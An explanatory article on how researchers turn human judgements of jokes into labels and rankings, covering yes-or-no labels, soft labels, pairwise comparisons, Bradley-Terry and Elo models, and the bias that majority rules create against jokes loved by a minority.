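# Judging jokes with yes-or-no labels and pairwise comparisons, and the bias towards majority taste

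## How can anyone measure whether a joke is funny?

Computational humour is the branch of computer science that studies programs that recognise, rate and write jokes. No instrument measures funniness, and there is no existing list of correct answers, so researchers ask people. They show jokes to a group, combine the verdicts into one result per joke and treat that result as the correct answer. Many then train a model to predict the result, because a model can judge thousands of jokes in the time a person needs for a few.

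Simpson, Do Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Humorousness and Metaphor Novelty with Gaussian Process Preference Learning*, paid American crowd workers to compare 4,030 short texts, most of them puns. Among the funniest was "Money is the Root of All Evil. For more info, send $10."

### Why comparing texts does not work

In some other areas of language research, a program can do the marking. A metric such as ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a machine's summary shares with a person's summary, and a large overlap is at least some sign of a decent summary. Overlap doesn't work this way for jokes. If "send $10" is replaced with "see below", almost every word of the example stays the same, but it is no longer a joke. Another comedian could start from the same proverb, share nothing with the original after the first sentence, and be funnier. *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson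 and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that tried to enlarge its training data with slightly reworded copies of jokes and got worse results. The team suspected that humour often depends on particular words and is lost when synonyms replace them.

In two studies, automatic measures did not track what people found funny. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *HUMORCHAIN*, built a system that writes humorous captions for images. People found 81% of its captions humorous, against 41% of those from a language model with a plain prompt, yet a standard measure of semantic similarity gave the two sets similar scores, 0.832 and 0.837. *Jokes Aside* (2026) tested four measures that need no reference text. They are based on the theory that a joke sets up one reading and then forces another, and they quantify how the two readings relate. None of the four correlated with people's ratings.

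Comparing a model's answer with a correct text is easier to defend when such a text exists, but the method is still unreliable. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) scored models' explanations of jokes by their overlap with human explanations, but acknowledged that such metrics suit the task badly. In *From Punchlines to Predictions*, Romanowski, Valois and Fukui (2025) asked models to pick out the lines in stand-up transcripts that had made the audience laugh. ChatGPT-4o scored 48.9% when a program matched its quotations by spelling and 25.4% when the program matched them by meaning.

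### From one joke to a trained model

A rater is a person who judges jokes for a study, a dataset or a contest, and the rater pool is the group whose judgements the researchers combine. A rater can give a binary label by saying yes or no to whether the $10 joke is funny. On a rating scale, she gives it a number, often from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, she sees it beside another joke and picks the funnier one. Simpson and colleagues chose pairwise comparisons because people use numbers inconsistently. One rater stays near the middle of the scale, another prefers the extremes, and the same rater may drift over time. Yes-or-no labels can't separate a good pun from a dreadful one, since both are at least somewhat humorous.

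In the study by Simpson and colleagues, raters compared the $10 joke with 14 other texts. Five raters judged each pair, which makes 70 judgements. An aggregation rule converts several raters' judgements into one label, score or ranking. Simpson and colleagues took the share of judgements in which raters picked the joke and subtracted the share in which they picked the other text. If raters had picked the joke 50 times, the other text 12 times and neither 8 times (invented figures), the joke's score would be (50 − 12)/70, or about 0.54. Many other studies fit a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each item one strength and uses the strengths to calculate how often each item beats another.

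Zhang and colleagues used binary labels. Five raters judged each caption, and it counted as humorous if at least two of them said yes, a lower bar than a majority. Such a rule produces a consensus label, the single label that researchers treat as correct in training or testing. If two of five raters liked the $10 joke and three did not, this rule would label it humorous, and the data would no longer show the three no votes.

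A discriminator is a model trained on human judgements to classify jokes as funny or not funny. Zhang and colleagues trained one on about 5,000 labelled captions and used it to screen the output of their caption generator. The discriminator estimates the probability that each new caption is humorous, and the system accepts the caption if that probability is at least 0.66. Otherwise, the system rewrites it up to five times and, if no version reaches the threshold, uses the one with the highest score. The team tested the discriminator on 266 captions held back from training, of which 120 (45%) were labelled humorous. Of the captions it accepted, 67% had that label, but it also rejected 55 of the 120 humorous ones. The test labels came from the same procedure as the training labels, so these figures measure how well the discriminator reproduces the judgements of that pool of labellers.

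A reward model gives a joke a score, whereas a discriminator gives it a yes-or-no label. Researchers train the reward model on human preferences, then use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) had language models write 50 candidate jokes for each assignment, then used a preference model fitted to human comparisons to choose the best. Their system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish at MWAHAHA, a 2026 joke-generation contest. However, the contest's organisers, Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), report in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* that Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts tied for first place in every subtask, so the ranking is weaker support for the method than it seems.

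A cheaper method is to use an LLM judge, a general large language model (the kind behind ChatGPT) that researchers prompt to rate or compare jokes without training it on the human labels. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) ranked nine joke-writing models this way, and two different judges produced nearly the same ranking. On hard pairs, where both jokes were funny, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. That level of agreement may still be low. In *HumorGen* (2026), three human raters agreed on 31.7% of pairs, and the LLM judge matched the human consensus on 58.3%.

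### Recognising a joke, liking it, laughing at it

Researchers who collect judgements about jokes may want to know whether a text is meant as a joke, how funny people on average find it, or whether a given person will laugh. The question "Is this humorous?" does not distinguish between these. *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017) asked raters about a tweet's intent separately from its funniness, to avoid confusing "not humorous" with "not funny".

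The dataset from HaHackathon, a 2021 contest run by Meaney and colleagues, allows a direct comparison between whether a text is meant to be humorous and how funny people find it. It holds 10,000 texts, and 20 American raters aged 18 to 70 judged each one. Raters first said whether the text was intended to be humorous, based on its form (such as a setup and punchline, or absurd content) and not on whether it amused them. Those who said yes then rated its funniness from 1 to 5 or chose "I don't get it". To enforce the distinction, the organisers discarded 301 batches of answers from raters who had recognised fewer than 60% of the conventional jokes in the batch, reasoning that these raters were evidently reporting what amused them.

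The raters agreed well on whether a text was a joke. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.736. The best computer system matched the majority's label 98.2% of the time. The raters agreed much less on how funny the jokes were, with an alpha of 0.124.

The contest teams could still predict a joke's average rating, with a typical error of about half a point, because averaging over many people irons out their differences. A single rater's answer is another matter. For the median joke the ratings had a variance of 1.79, which is a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. So a person who knew the average exactly, and used it to guess what one rater had answered, would typically miss by that much on a five-point scale. (Some of the spread may be inconsistency within raters; the dataset cannot separate that from real differences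 between them.)

A joke's average rating is a poor guide to whether readers disagreed about it. The organisers asked systems to predict whether a joke's ratings had varied more than the median joke's, and the top-ranked system was right 49.4% of the time, about the same as chance. They also calculated that if a system knew every joke's exact average rating, the simple rule of calling all jokes above 2 controversial would be right 58% of the time. The pooled labels on these 10,000 texts are therefore almost perfect for deciding whether the $10 line is a joke, but nearly useless for predicting whether a particular reader will laugh at it.

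*Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022), a later analysis of the same ratings, also separates recognising a joke from getting it. For texts from a joke collection, all meant to be funny, men and women failed to recognise them as jokes at almost the same rate, in 3.8% and 3.7% of ratings. But women chose "I don't get it" more often, in 7.35% of ratings compared with 5.77% for men.

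*The relative importance of joke and audience characteristics in eliciting amusement* (Rosenbusch, Evans and Zeelenberg, 2022) found that differences between listeners explained more of the variation in funniness ratings than differences between jokes did. The fit between a particular listener and a particular joke explained the most. A joke's average score doesn't measure that fit. People are also not especially good at guessing it for others. When Romanowski and colleagues asked human evaluators to find the lines that a stand-up audience had laughed at, the evaluators scored 41%, below the best models' 51%.

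### From spotting jokes to ranking them

The field began with the easiest of these problems, separating humorous texts from other texts. Mihalcea and Strapparava (2005), in *Making Computers Laugh*, showed that a program could learn to do this. Their non-jokes were news headlines, proverbs and sentences from a large sample of English, so the first half of the $10 joke could have served as a non-joke. Other researchers later chose non-jokes closer to the jokes in vocabulary and length, but the labels were still yes or no. Potash, Romanov and Rumshisky (2016), in *#HashtagWars*, studied degrees of funniness. They collected 9,658 tweets that viewers had sent to a comedy show, which picked ten favourites and a winner for each topic, and tested whether programs could tell which of two tweets the show had preferred. The best program was right 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simpson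 and colleagues later placed each joke on a continuous scale. By 2026 the contests had moved to machine-written jokes. Both MWAHAHA and the Spanish-language contest at IberLEF (2026) have people choose between two generated jokes, then use those choices to rank the competing systems by Elo rating, the method used to rank chess players.

Potash and colleagues called their labels correct only "with respect to the show's sense of humor", and every dataset of this kind needs the same sort of qualification. The 70 judgements of the $10 joke came from American users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who earned roughly the federal minimum wage. Using more raters gives a steadier estimate of that pool's preferences, but another pool may have different ones. When Simpson and colleagues used four raters per pair, the ranking correlated at 0.99 with the ranking from all five,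 partly because the four were among the five. Tikhonov and Ivanov trained a model on votes from the website Reddit, and it predicted 83% of the preferences in other Reddit data. On two sets of comparisons from elsewhere, it predicted only 52% and 51%, barely better than chance. The jokes differed between the sets as well as the people, so taste may not explain the whole drop. A model they trained on paid raters' preferences did better in the opposite direction, predicting 72% of the preferences on Reddit.

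Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system leans towards captions that appeal to the majority, a tendency called majority-preference bias here. Pooled judgements estimate what a group likes, but even within a single pool, it is unclear whose taste they reflect when a few members love a joke and the rest do not find it funny.

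## What does a yes-or-no funniness label record?

A rater who says a joke is funny has compared how much it amused her with how much amusement she thinks the word "funny" requires. The dataset records only her answer. Suppose five people read the same pun and feel 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6 points of amusement on a private scale from 0 to 10. If they all say yes at 3 points or more, the pun gets four yeses. If they all require at least 5, it gets one, and a majority vote labels it not funny, although it amused everybody as much as before.

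A yes also doesn't record how much the joke amused the rater. That matters for a program that has to reply to jokes. Simpson and colleagues suggest a groan for a terrible joke, a chuckle for a middling one and uproarious laughter for a clever one.

### What moves the threshold

The wording of the question helps set the threshold for a yes. In their guidelines, Zhang and colleagues told raters to mark a caption as humorous if it feels amusing or makes the reader smile, but also if it has a recognisable comic logic or resembles a natural human joke. A rater who sees how a pun works but doesn't enjoy it could justify either answer.

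*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) is about hate speech, not jokes, but the problem is similar. It cites survey research in which small changes in wording or order altered people's answers, more so for opinions than for facts. It also reports an experiment in which raters found offensive language in 40.0% of the tweets when they answered questions about hate speech and offensive language on one screen, and in 33.8% under another ordering of the questions.

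A rater's label can also depend on what they have just read. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), a rater who scored texts for subjectivity noticed that after several highly subjective texts, the next one got a lower score than it otherwise might have. If jokes work the same way, a decent pun is less likely to be labelled funny after three excellent ones. Two versions of the *3 Witz-Dimensionen Humor Test (3WD)*, which psychologists use to test people's sense of humour, treat the first five of their 35 jokes and cartoons as a warm-up.

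Standards can also drift over weeks. Hollingworth (1911), in *Judgments of the Comic*, had ten students sort 39 jokes into ten piles, from funniest (pile 1) to least funny (pile 10), once a week for five weeks. The average joke moved from about pile 5.5 to pile 6.2. Hollingworth thought the jokes had lost more of their funniness than this shows, because the students had to keep using all ten piles, so their standard for each pile fell as the jokes became less funny. If so, a joke recorded in the same pile all five weeks had still become less funny.

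Sometimes things outside the joke change the amusement itself. In *The Comic, not the Comedy*, Johnson and Mistry showed 169 students five jokes, credited either to famous comedians or to celebrities who were not comedians. The average rating was 40.4 out of 100 with the comedians' names and 27.3 with the others. The gap shrank to 34.3 against 30.9 in a second experiment, which matched the celebrities for likeability and had each student rate jokes of both kinds, so part of the first gap may have been due to affection for the comedians. It vanished in a third experiment, which gave the tellers' professions but hid their names. In *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies*, people rated jokes as funnier when they heard others laugh afterwards. Heintz, Forabosco and colleagues (2023) found in *Humor comprehension and appreciation* that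 testing whether people understand a joke can also bias their ratings of it.

Researchers can average out some of these influences. If each rater sees the jokes in a different random order, order affects different jokes for different people. But everyone reads the same question, and adding raters doesn't correct a shift they all share.

### From five answers to one label

For a fixed question and setting, let p be the share of the population that would say yes to a given joke. Researchers ask n randomly chosen people, who answer independently, and label the joke funny if at least k say yes. The chance of exactly j yeses is C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. Adding this up from j = k to j = n gives the chance of a "funny" label.

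If 30% of people find a joke funny, the chance that none of five raters says yes is 0.7⁵, or 17%. The chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or 36%. That leaves a 47% chance of two or more yeses, so a rule that requires at least two yeses labels the joke funny almost half the time. A rule that requires at least three does so only 16% of the time.

| Share who find the joke funny | At least 2 of 5 | At least 3 of 5 | At least 10 of 20 |
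|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 26% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 47% | 16% | 5% |
| 50% | 81% | 50% | 59% |
| 70% | 97% | 84% | 98% |

Raising the threshold by one vote makes little difference to a joke that 70% of people like, but one that 30% like becomes two thirds less likely to be kept. Zhang and colleagues used the two-of-five rule, which they called lenient, to keep diverse kinds of humour in the data.

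Asking more people doesn't help such a joke either. A larger panel measures p more accurately, but 30% is still below a bar of 50%. With 20 raters and a bar of ten votes, the joke's chance of passing drops to 5%. Even with the bar at two fifths, or eight votes out of 20, its chance is 23%, half of what it was with five raters. Minority jokes that pass a small panel mostly do so because the panel happened to include an unusually large share of people who find them funny.

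A second panel of five new raters may label the 30% joke differently by chance, even if no rater changes her mind or makes a mistake. Under the two-of-five rule, the two panels' labels differ 50% of the time. Under the three-of-five rule, they differ 27% of the time, but mainly because both panels usually reject the joke. If the first panel accepts it under that rule, the second has an 84% chance of rejecting it.

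The labels alone also can't show what kinds of jokes a dataset contains. Zhang and colleagues labelled 2,511 of their 5,320 captions humorous, or 47%. A two-of-five rule would produce that figure if 47% of the captions amused everyone and the rest amused no one, or if each caption amused 30% of people.

Some datasets set a minimum number of votes but have no fixed panel of raters. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) includes a set of 15,910 posts from Reddit's jokes forum in which a joke counts as funny if it received more than 200 upvotes. Here k is 201 and n is unknown, because the upvote count doesn't include people who read the joke without upvoting it. So a joke that amused 2% of a huge readership counts as funny, but a joke with 150 readers doesn't, even if most of them loved it.

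### Liked by many or loved by a few

Suppose joke A gets 10 out of 10 from 30% of people and 0 from everyone else, while joke B gets 4 from 60% of people and 0 from the rest. A has the higher average rating, 3.0 to B's 2.4. But if raters say yes to any joke that amused them at all, yes-or-no labels favour B. A majority of a five-person panel would label B funny 68% of the time and A 16%.

Joke A is polarising, meaning that some raters like it very much and others dislike it or do not find it funny. The binary label records how many raters like it but not how much. But that result depends on the threshold. If raters say yes only from 5 points upwards, A keeps its 30% and B loses all its votes. Asking "Is this hilarious?" instead of "Is this funny?" could therefore reverse the order of the two jokes.

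Ranking A first by average rating assumes that a 10 represents more than twice as much amusement as a 4. It also depends on A's fans using the top of the scale. If they never give more than 7, A's average falls to 2.1, below B's. A's original average is also the same as that of a joke everyone rates 3, so researchers need a measure of how widely the ratings spread to tell those two jokes apart.

### HaHackathon: a label, a rating and a measure of disagreement

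HaHackathon, the 2021 contest, collected all three measures for the same texts. Meaney and colleagues took 8,000 of the 10,000 texts from Twitter, from joke accounts and from others such as celebrity, trivia and film quotation accounts. The other 2,000 came from a collection of short jokes. Because the contest also covered offence, the organisers picked half of those 2,000 for being at the expense of groups often targeted by hate speech.

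The raters came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, and five people from each of four age groups judged each text. In a later paper, Meaney and colleagues reported that 1,821 people gave 202,369 ratings in all, and found differences by age and gender.

Raters answered yes or no to whether each text was intended to be humorous, not whether they found it funny. A text was labelled humorous if at least half of its raters said yes, which gave 6,179 humorous texts and 3,821 others. Most raters agree on whether a text is a joke, so the share who say yes is usually close to 0 or 1, and the cut-off rarely matters.

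It still matters for some texts. One was a riddle that begins like a homophobic joke and ends with the answer "A human being". It came from a humorous source, but slightly under half of its raters recognised it as a joke, so its official label is "not humorous". The ten best systems all classified it as humorous, and the contest marked them wrong.

The funniness rating averages the scores of only the raters who said yes, with "I don't get it" counted as 0. If ten of 20 raters see no joke in a text and the other ten give it a 4, its funniness rating is 4.0. For offence, the organisers counted each no as a 0, and by that rule the text would have scored 2.0. The published average therefore measures how funny a joke is to the people who recognised it as one, and it does not fall when other raters see no joke.

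A humorous text was labelled "controversial" if the variance of its funniness ratings was above 1.79, the median in the training data. Splitting at the median makes about half the jokes controversial, however much people disagree overall. The label also doesn't distinguish polarising jokes from jokes whose ratings are evenly spread. If 30% of raters give a joke 5 and the rest give it 1, the variance is 3.4. If the ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the variance is 2.0. Both jokes are labelled controversial.

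Sixty-three teams took part. For each measure, the table shows the best result and the score of a system that ignores the text and always gives the same answer.

| What systems had to predict | Same answer every time | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the text is humorous (accuracy) | about 62% | 98.2% |
| Average funniness rating (typical error, in points) | about 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Whether the joke is controversial (F1) | 0.624 | 0.630 |

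An error of half a point on the funniness rating is only slightly better than guessing the mean every time, because the average ratings barely differ from joke to joke. *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 7* (2021), a paper by one of the competing teams, gives their mean as 2.24 and their standard deviation as 0.56, so a system that always answered 2.24 would be off by about 0.56. No system could have reached zero error, because each average rests on about 18 ratings with a variance of 1.79, and chance alone moves it by roughly 0.3 points. The winner closed about a quarter of the gap between 0.56 and 0.3.

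The controversy results are worse. They are reported as accuracy and F1, which combines the share of a system's "controversial" verdicts that are right with the share of controversial jokes that it finds. Five teams have the same accuracy, 45.37%, and the same F1, 0.6242, which are the scores for calling every joke controversial. The top-ranked system's F1 was 0.006 higher. Its accuracy was 49.4%, lower than the roughly 54.6% it would have got by calling no joke controversial.

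The team SarcasmDet came third, scoring almost as well as the winner, with a crude rule: it predicted each joke's funniness and labelled a joke controversial if the rating was 3 or more. The rule has some logic, because when nobody finds a joke funny, all its ratings are near the bottom of the scale and can't differ much. In *We Are Humor Beings* (2015), ten people rated each cartoon scene, and the standard deviation was 1.09 for the funny scenes and 0.73 for the unfunny ones. In HaHackathon, though, the correlation between funniness and controversy was only 0.15.

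The systems were small language models by today's standards, so a newer one might do better, but the labels would still limit its performance. A variance calculated from 18 ratings is uncertain by roughly a third of its value, so a joke near the 1.79 cutoff could easily get a different label with new raters, just as the 30% joke does under a two-of-five rule.

### Keeping the share of yeses

A soft label is a simple alternative to the yes-or-no consensus label. It stores the share of raters who said yes. If six of 20 raters find a joke funny, its soft label is 0.3, but a majority rule would record "not funny". Jokes with nine and ten yeses out of 20 get similar soft labels, 0.45 and 0.50, whereas a cutoff at half would give them opposite labels. A model can train on these shares directly.

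Soft labels avoid a distortion that majority labels introduce across a dataset. Suppose each of 100 jokes amuses a different 30% of people. A three-of-five majority rule labels about 16 of them funny and 84 not funny, which makes the collection look like a few good jokes and many bad ones. The soft labels average 0.30, which matches the share of people each joke amuses.

A single joke's soft label is still rough when the panel is small. With five raters it can take only six values, and the standard error for the 30% joke is 0.20. In 17% of these panels nobody says yes, so the joke gets a soft label of 0, the same as a text nobody finds funny. The standard error falls to 0.10 with 20 raters and to 0.05 with about 80. Extra raters are more useful here than under a majority rule, because they bring the soft label closer to 0.3 instead of making a rejection more certain.

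Soft labels have all the problems that arise before the answers are counted. They depend on the same thresholds and wording as the majority label, and they don't record intensity either, so joke A gets 0.3 and joke B gets 0.6 however funny each rater found them. They also don't measure disagreement separately, because the variance of a set of yes-or-no answers is p(1 − p), which depends only on p, the share of yes answers.

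To preserve the difference between A and B, a dataset has to keep the full distribution of ratings, which for A is 30% tens and 70% zeros. The distribution still doesn't show who gave the tens. If two jokes each have a soft label of 0.3, the same people may love both, or the two groups of fans may not overlap at all. Telling these cases apart requires a record of each rater's answers.

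## How do pairwise comparisons become a ranking of jokes?

Suppose one rater calls a joke funny if it gives her at least 3 points of amusement on her private scale, while another requires 5. Both get 4 points from one pun and 2 from another. Only the first rater labels the 4-point pun funny, but both pick it as the funnier of the two. A rater's threshold doesn't affect her comparison because she applies the same standard to both jokes. Habits on a rating scale, such as never giving the top score, don't affect it for the same reason.

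However, a comparison doesn't show whether either joke is funny. A rater who would score two jokes 9 and 8 gives the same answer as one who would score them 1 and 0. Even if every joke is bad, the best of them still ranks first.

The wording of the question still matters. The guidelines Zhang and colleagues gave raters for comparing captions mixed amusement with cleverness, much as their yes-or-no guidelines did.

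### Ties, "both bad" and the order of the jokes

Extra answer options can recover some of the lost information. Zhang and colleagues let raters answer "tie" if both captions were humorous and about equally good, and "both not funny" if neither was funny enough for the rater. The "both not funny" option reintroduces the personal threshold, because each rater decides how funny is funny enough.

Tikhonov and Ivanov collected similar answers on Humor Arena, their website for comparing jokes written by language models. They released 2,543 comparisons from 391 sessions. Each comparison has one of four outcomes: one joke wins, the other wins, both are good, or both are bad. Before training their preference model, they discarded the both-good and both-bad answers. Only those answers showed whether people thought the jokes were good, so the model could learn which of two jokes people choose but not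 whether they think the chosen joke is good.

Other researchers keep ties and count each as half a win for both jokes. If 50 raters prefer one joke, 20 prefer the other and 30 call it a tie, the first joke's win rate is 65% with ties counted as half wins and 71% with ties left out. Zhang and colleagues defined both kinds of rate. Their main figures seem to use half wins, since a rate of 30.5% in 300 comparisons is 91.5 wins.

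Raters may also favour whichever joke they read first. If two jokes share a setup, the second may be less surprising. This is a real risk with machine-written jokes, as Ajayi and Mitra note that different models often use similar setups and wording when given the same prompt. Randomising the order stops these effects from consistently favouring one joke, but they still influence individual answers. If 80% of people prefer joke X to joke Y, but a fifth of answers go to the joke shown first, whichever it is, X will win only 74% of comparisons in random order.

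### One strength per joke

The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into a ranking. It gives each joke i a positive strength s_i and sets the chance that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

If three jokes, X, Y and Z, have strengths 4, 2 and 1, X beats Y in 4/(4 + 2) of comparisons, or 67%. Y also beats Z in 67%, and X beats Z in 80%. Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same percentages, so only the ratios between strengths are meaningful, and no particular strength marks the point at which a joke becomes funny.

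In practice researchers know the choices and have to work out the strengths. They usually do so by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Suppose 30 raters compare each pair. X beats Y 20 times to 10, Y beats Z 20 times to 10, but X beats Z only 18 times to 12. The likelihood is the product of the model's probabilities for all 90 answers:

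P(X beats Y)^20 × P(Y beats X)^10 × P(Y beats Z)^20 × P(Z beats Y)^10 × P(X beats Z)^18 × P(Z beats X)^12.

At its maximum, the number of wins that the model expects for each joke equals the number that the joke actually got. X has 38 wins, Y has 30 and Z has 22. A simple algorithm, which Ajayi and Mitra also use, starts with equal strengths and repeatedly replaces each one with

s_i = W_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (s_i + s_j)],

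where W_i is the joke's total wins and n_ij is the number of times raters compared it with joke j. Starting from strengths of 1, the first round gives X 38/(15 + 15), or 1.27, Y 1.00 and Z 0.73. After more rounds the strengths settle at about 1.44, 1.00 and 0.69, if Y's is held at 1.

| Pair | Observed | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| X beats Y | 67% | 59% |
| Y beats Z | 67% | 59% |
| X beats Z | 60% | 68% |

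The ranking X, Y, Z looks reasonable, but the model gets every percentage wrong by about eight points. These errors are unavoidable because the model assumes that one strength per joke explains every comparison, so odds multiply along a chain. If X beats Y by two to one and Y beats Z by two to one, X must beat Z by four to one. With only 30 raters per pair, chance could explain part of the difference between four to one and a result of 18 to 12, but the same percentages with 3,000 raters per pair would show that the assumption is false.

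When raters' tastes differ, their comparisons may not produce a ranking. Suppose a third of raters rank the jokes X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X and the rest Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. A model that assigns each joke a strength fits these results best by giving all three the same strength. It then predicts even odds for every pair, although every rater has firm preferences. When tastes differ, a joke's strength summarizes the choices of the whole pool and may not match any individual rater's preferences.

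### Elo ratings

Elo ratings express the same strengths on a logarithmic scale. A joke's rating is R = 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant, which turns the Bradley-Terry formula into

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

Doubling a joke's strength adds 120 points. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 could therefore appear as ratings of 1120, 1000 and 880.

The traditional Elo method instead processes comparisons one at a time and moves points from the loser to the winner after each, with more points for an unexpected win. The ratings therefore depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose two jokes start at 1000, each beats the other once, and a single comparison can move at most 32 points. The joke that won most recently finishes at 1001.5 and the other at 998.5. Favoring recent results makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but the text of a joke stays the same. Ajayi and Mitra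 averaged the Elo ratings from ten random orders, but used a Bradley-Terry fit, which ignores order, for their main ranking.

### How many comparisons does a ranking need?

A set of n jokes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 50 candidate jokes that Tikhonov and Ivanov generated for each contest assignment form 1,225 pairs, and the 4,030 texts in the study by Simpson and colleagues form about 8.1 million. Researchers can skip most of them because the model can compare two jokes indirectly, through other jokes that both were compared with. For example, comparisons of X with Y and Y with Z also provide evidence about how X compares with Z.

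The comparisons have to link all the jokes. If raters compare puns only with puns and riddles only with riddles, the results can't show how the best pun ranks against the best riddle. If a joke wins every comparison, a higher strength always fits the data slightly better, so the best estimate of its strength is infinite.

Tikhonov and Ivanov begin with random pairs, then choose pairs that link separate groups. They also prioritise dissimilar candidates. They cite research showing that, under some conditions, the number of pairs needed to rank n items grows in proportion to n log n. Going from 50 jokes to 100 would then take about 2.4 times as many comparisons, rather than the roughly 4 times needed to compare every pair.

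Ajayi and Mitra measured how comparing fewer pairs affected the agreement between their two LLM judges' rankings. Their nine joke-writing models form 36 pairs for each prompt. The average agreement, measured by Kendall's tau (on which 1 means an identical order), was 0.89 with all 36 pairs, 0.86 with 12 and 0.81 with eight. But they were ranking models, whose results build up over hundreds of prompts, while a single joke has only the votes on that joke.

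Close pairs need the most votes. If 55% of people prefer joke X to joke Y, it takes about 400 independent votes before X's five-point margin over 50% is twice its standard error. With 100 votes, the standard error is as large as the margin.

### Pairs that nobody compared

Some datasets contain pairs that no rater saw side by side. For each topic in #HashtagWars, Potash and colleagues paired each of the comedy show's ten favourite tweets with every tweet outside the ten. They also paired the winner with each of the other nine favourites. A topic with n tweets therefore gives 10(n − 10) + 9 pairs. An average topic had 112 tweets and produced 1,029 pairs, and all 86 topics produced 88,494.

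That is far less evidence than 88,494 separate judgements would provide. If the show had picked a different tenth favourite for an average topic, about a hundred pairs would have changed. The data also contain no pairs among the nine runners-up or among the roughly 100 tweets outside the top ten, so the labels cover only a sixth of the possible pairs. Potash and colleagues randomised the order of the tweets in each pair to balance the labels, but this can't correct for any effect of the order in which the show read the tweets.

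Preferences also varied by topic. A rule that always picked the tweet with more negative sentiment was right 71% of the time on "Make TV Shows Evil", 22% on its worst topic, and 51% on average over all topics. Eight teams took part in a 2017 contest based on the dataset (Hossain, Krumm and colleagues, 2020, *SemEval-2020 Task 7*).

*Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released more than 250 million ratings of over 2.2 million captions from eight years of *The New Yorker*'s weekly cartoon caption contest. Readers rate one caption at a time on a three-point scale from unfunny to funny. Researchers can then derive a pairwise comparison by treating the caption with the higher average rating as the funnier one. Because readers don't have to compare the two captions, their personal thresholds still affect the ratings, though with thousands of ratings per caption the strict and lenient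 raters largely balance out.

A typical week brings about 7,000 captions and between 500,000 and a million ratings, which would be 70 to 140 each if they were spread evenly. Instead, a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which keeps shifting effort towards the options that look best so far, shows promising captions more often. Leading captions get 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, and those unlikely to win get fewer than 100. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 (an assumed figure), an average from 2,500 ratings has a standard error of 0.012, and an average from 80 has one of 0.067. Derived pairs are therefore reliable near the top and much less so lower down. If one reader in ten loves a caption that the rest dislike, the algorithm will probably stop showing it early, after only a handful of its fans have rated it.

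When people compare *New Yorker* captions directly, they often disagree. Potash and colleagues quote a 2015 study by Shahaf and colleagues in which only 35% of the pairs with at least five raters reached 80% agreement. That may be no better than chance. Five raters choosing by coin toss would reach 80% agreement on 37.5% of pairs. Ten would reach it on only about 11%, so whether the result beats chance depends on how many people judged each pair.

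### MWAHAHA: ranking the joke writers

In MWAHAHA, raters compared two outputs written for the same assignment, but their choices ranked the systems, not the individual jokes. According to the contest page, SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), most jokes had to either include two words that rarely occur together or relate to a news headline, so that systems could not simply retrieve old jokes. In a separate task, systems wrote captions for animated images.

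Anyone on the internet could vote except people who had submitted a system, as Chiruzzo (2026) reminded participants in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission*. The organisers also paid raters from Prolific. According to the MWAHAHA results page, the organisers fitted a Bradley-Terry model and put the strengths on an Elo-like scale. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new sets of votes at random from the real ones, fitting the model to each and seeing how much the ratings change. Raters could skip a pair, but the vote counts exclude skips, so the ratings don't show whether people skipped pairs because both jokes were bad.

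The organisers gave each system a rank of one plus the number of systems that were significantly better. This rule can rank a system above a higher-rated one because its rating is less precise. In the English results of a practice round, reported in *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025), a system rated 1020 shared second place with eight others, while one rated 1021 came fourth. The lower-rated system had a wider confidence interval, with an upper limit of 1063 instead of 1050, so fewer systems were significantly better than it.

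In the same round, one Spanish system had a rating of 340 with an interval from −1445 to 455. We would expect such a long lower tail if the system won very few comparisons. Some of the random redraws would then contain none of its wins, so its estimated strength would fall towards zero and its rating towards minus infinity.

Thirty-seven teams entered the final evaluation. Tikhonov and Ivanov's winning English entry, lmfaoooo, had a rating of 1041 and an interval from 1009 to 1064. That 55-point range is modest in terms of votes, because a system 55 points ahead of another should win 58% of their comparisons. But the top ratings were close, and Castro and colleagues report that most elaborate systems beat the Gemini baseline only marginally, with overlapping intervals.

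### Predicting which joke people choose

To pick one joke from 50, lmfaoooo needed a model that could predict the raters' choices. Tikhonov and Ivanov first had a language model describe how the two jokes in each training pair differed. They grouped thousands of these descriptions into 17 features, such as "Clear Punchline", "Economy of Words" and "Dark Humor". They then had a language model score jokes on these features and fitted a regression to find which features were associated with winning.

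A language model scored the jokes on each feature in two ways. In the pointwise version, it scored each joke alone. For example, a joke about garages charging for air, with the punchline "It's called inflation", got 1.0 for its clear punchline and 0.0 for dark humour. In the pairwise version, it judged which of two jokes fitted each feature better. In a third method, the baseline, a language model judged which joke was better without using any features. All three methods were tested on predicting the same human preferences.

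| Data | Pairwise features | Pointwise features | Plain LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 63% | 41% |
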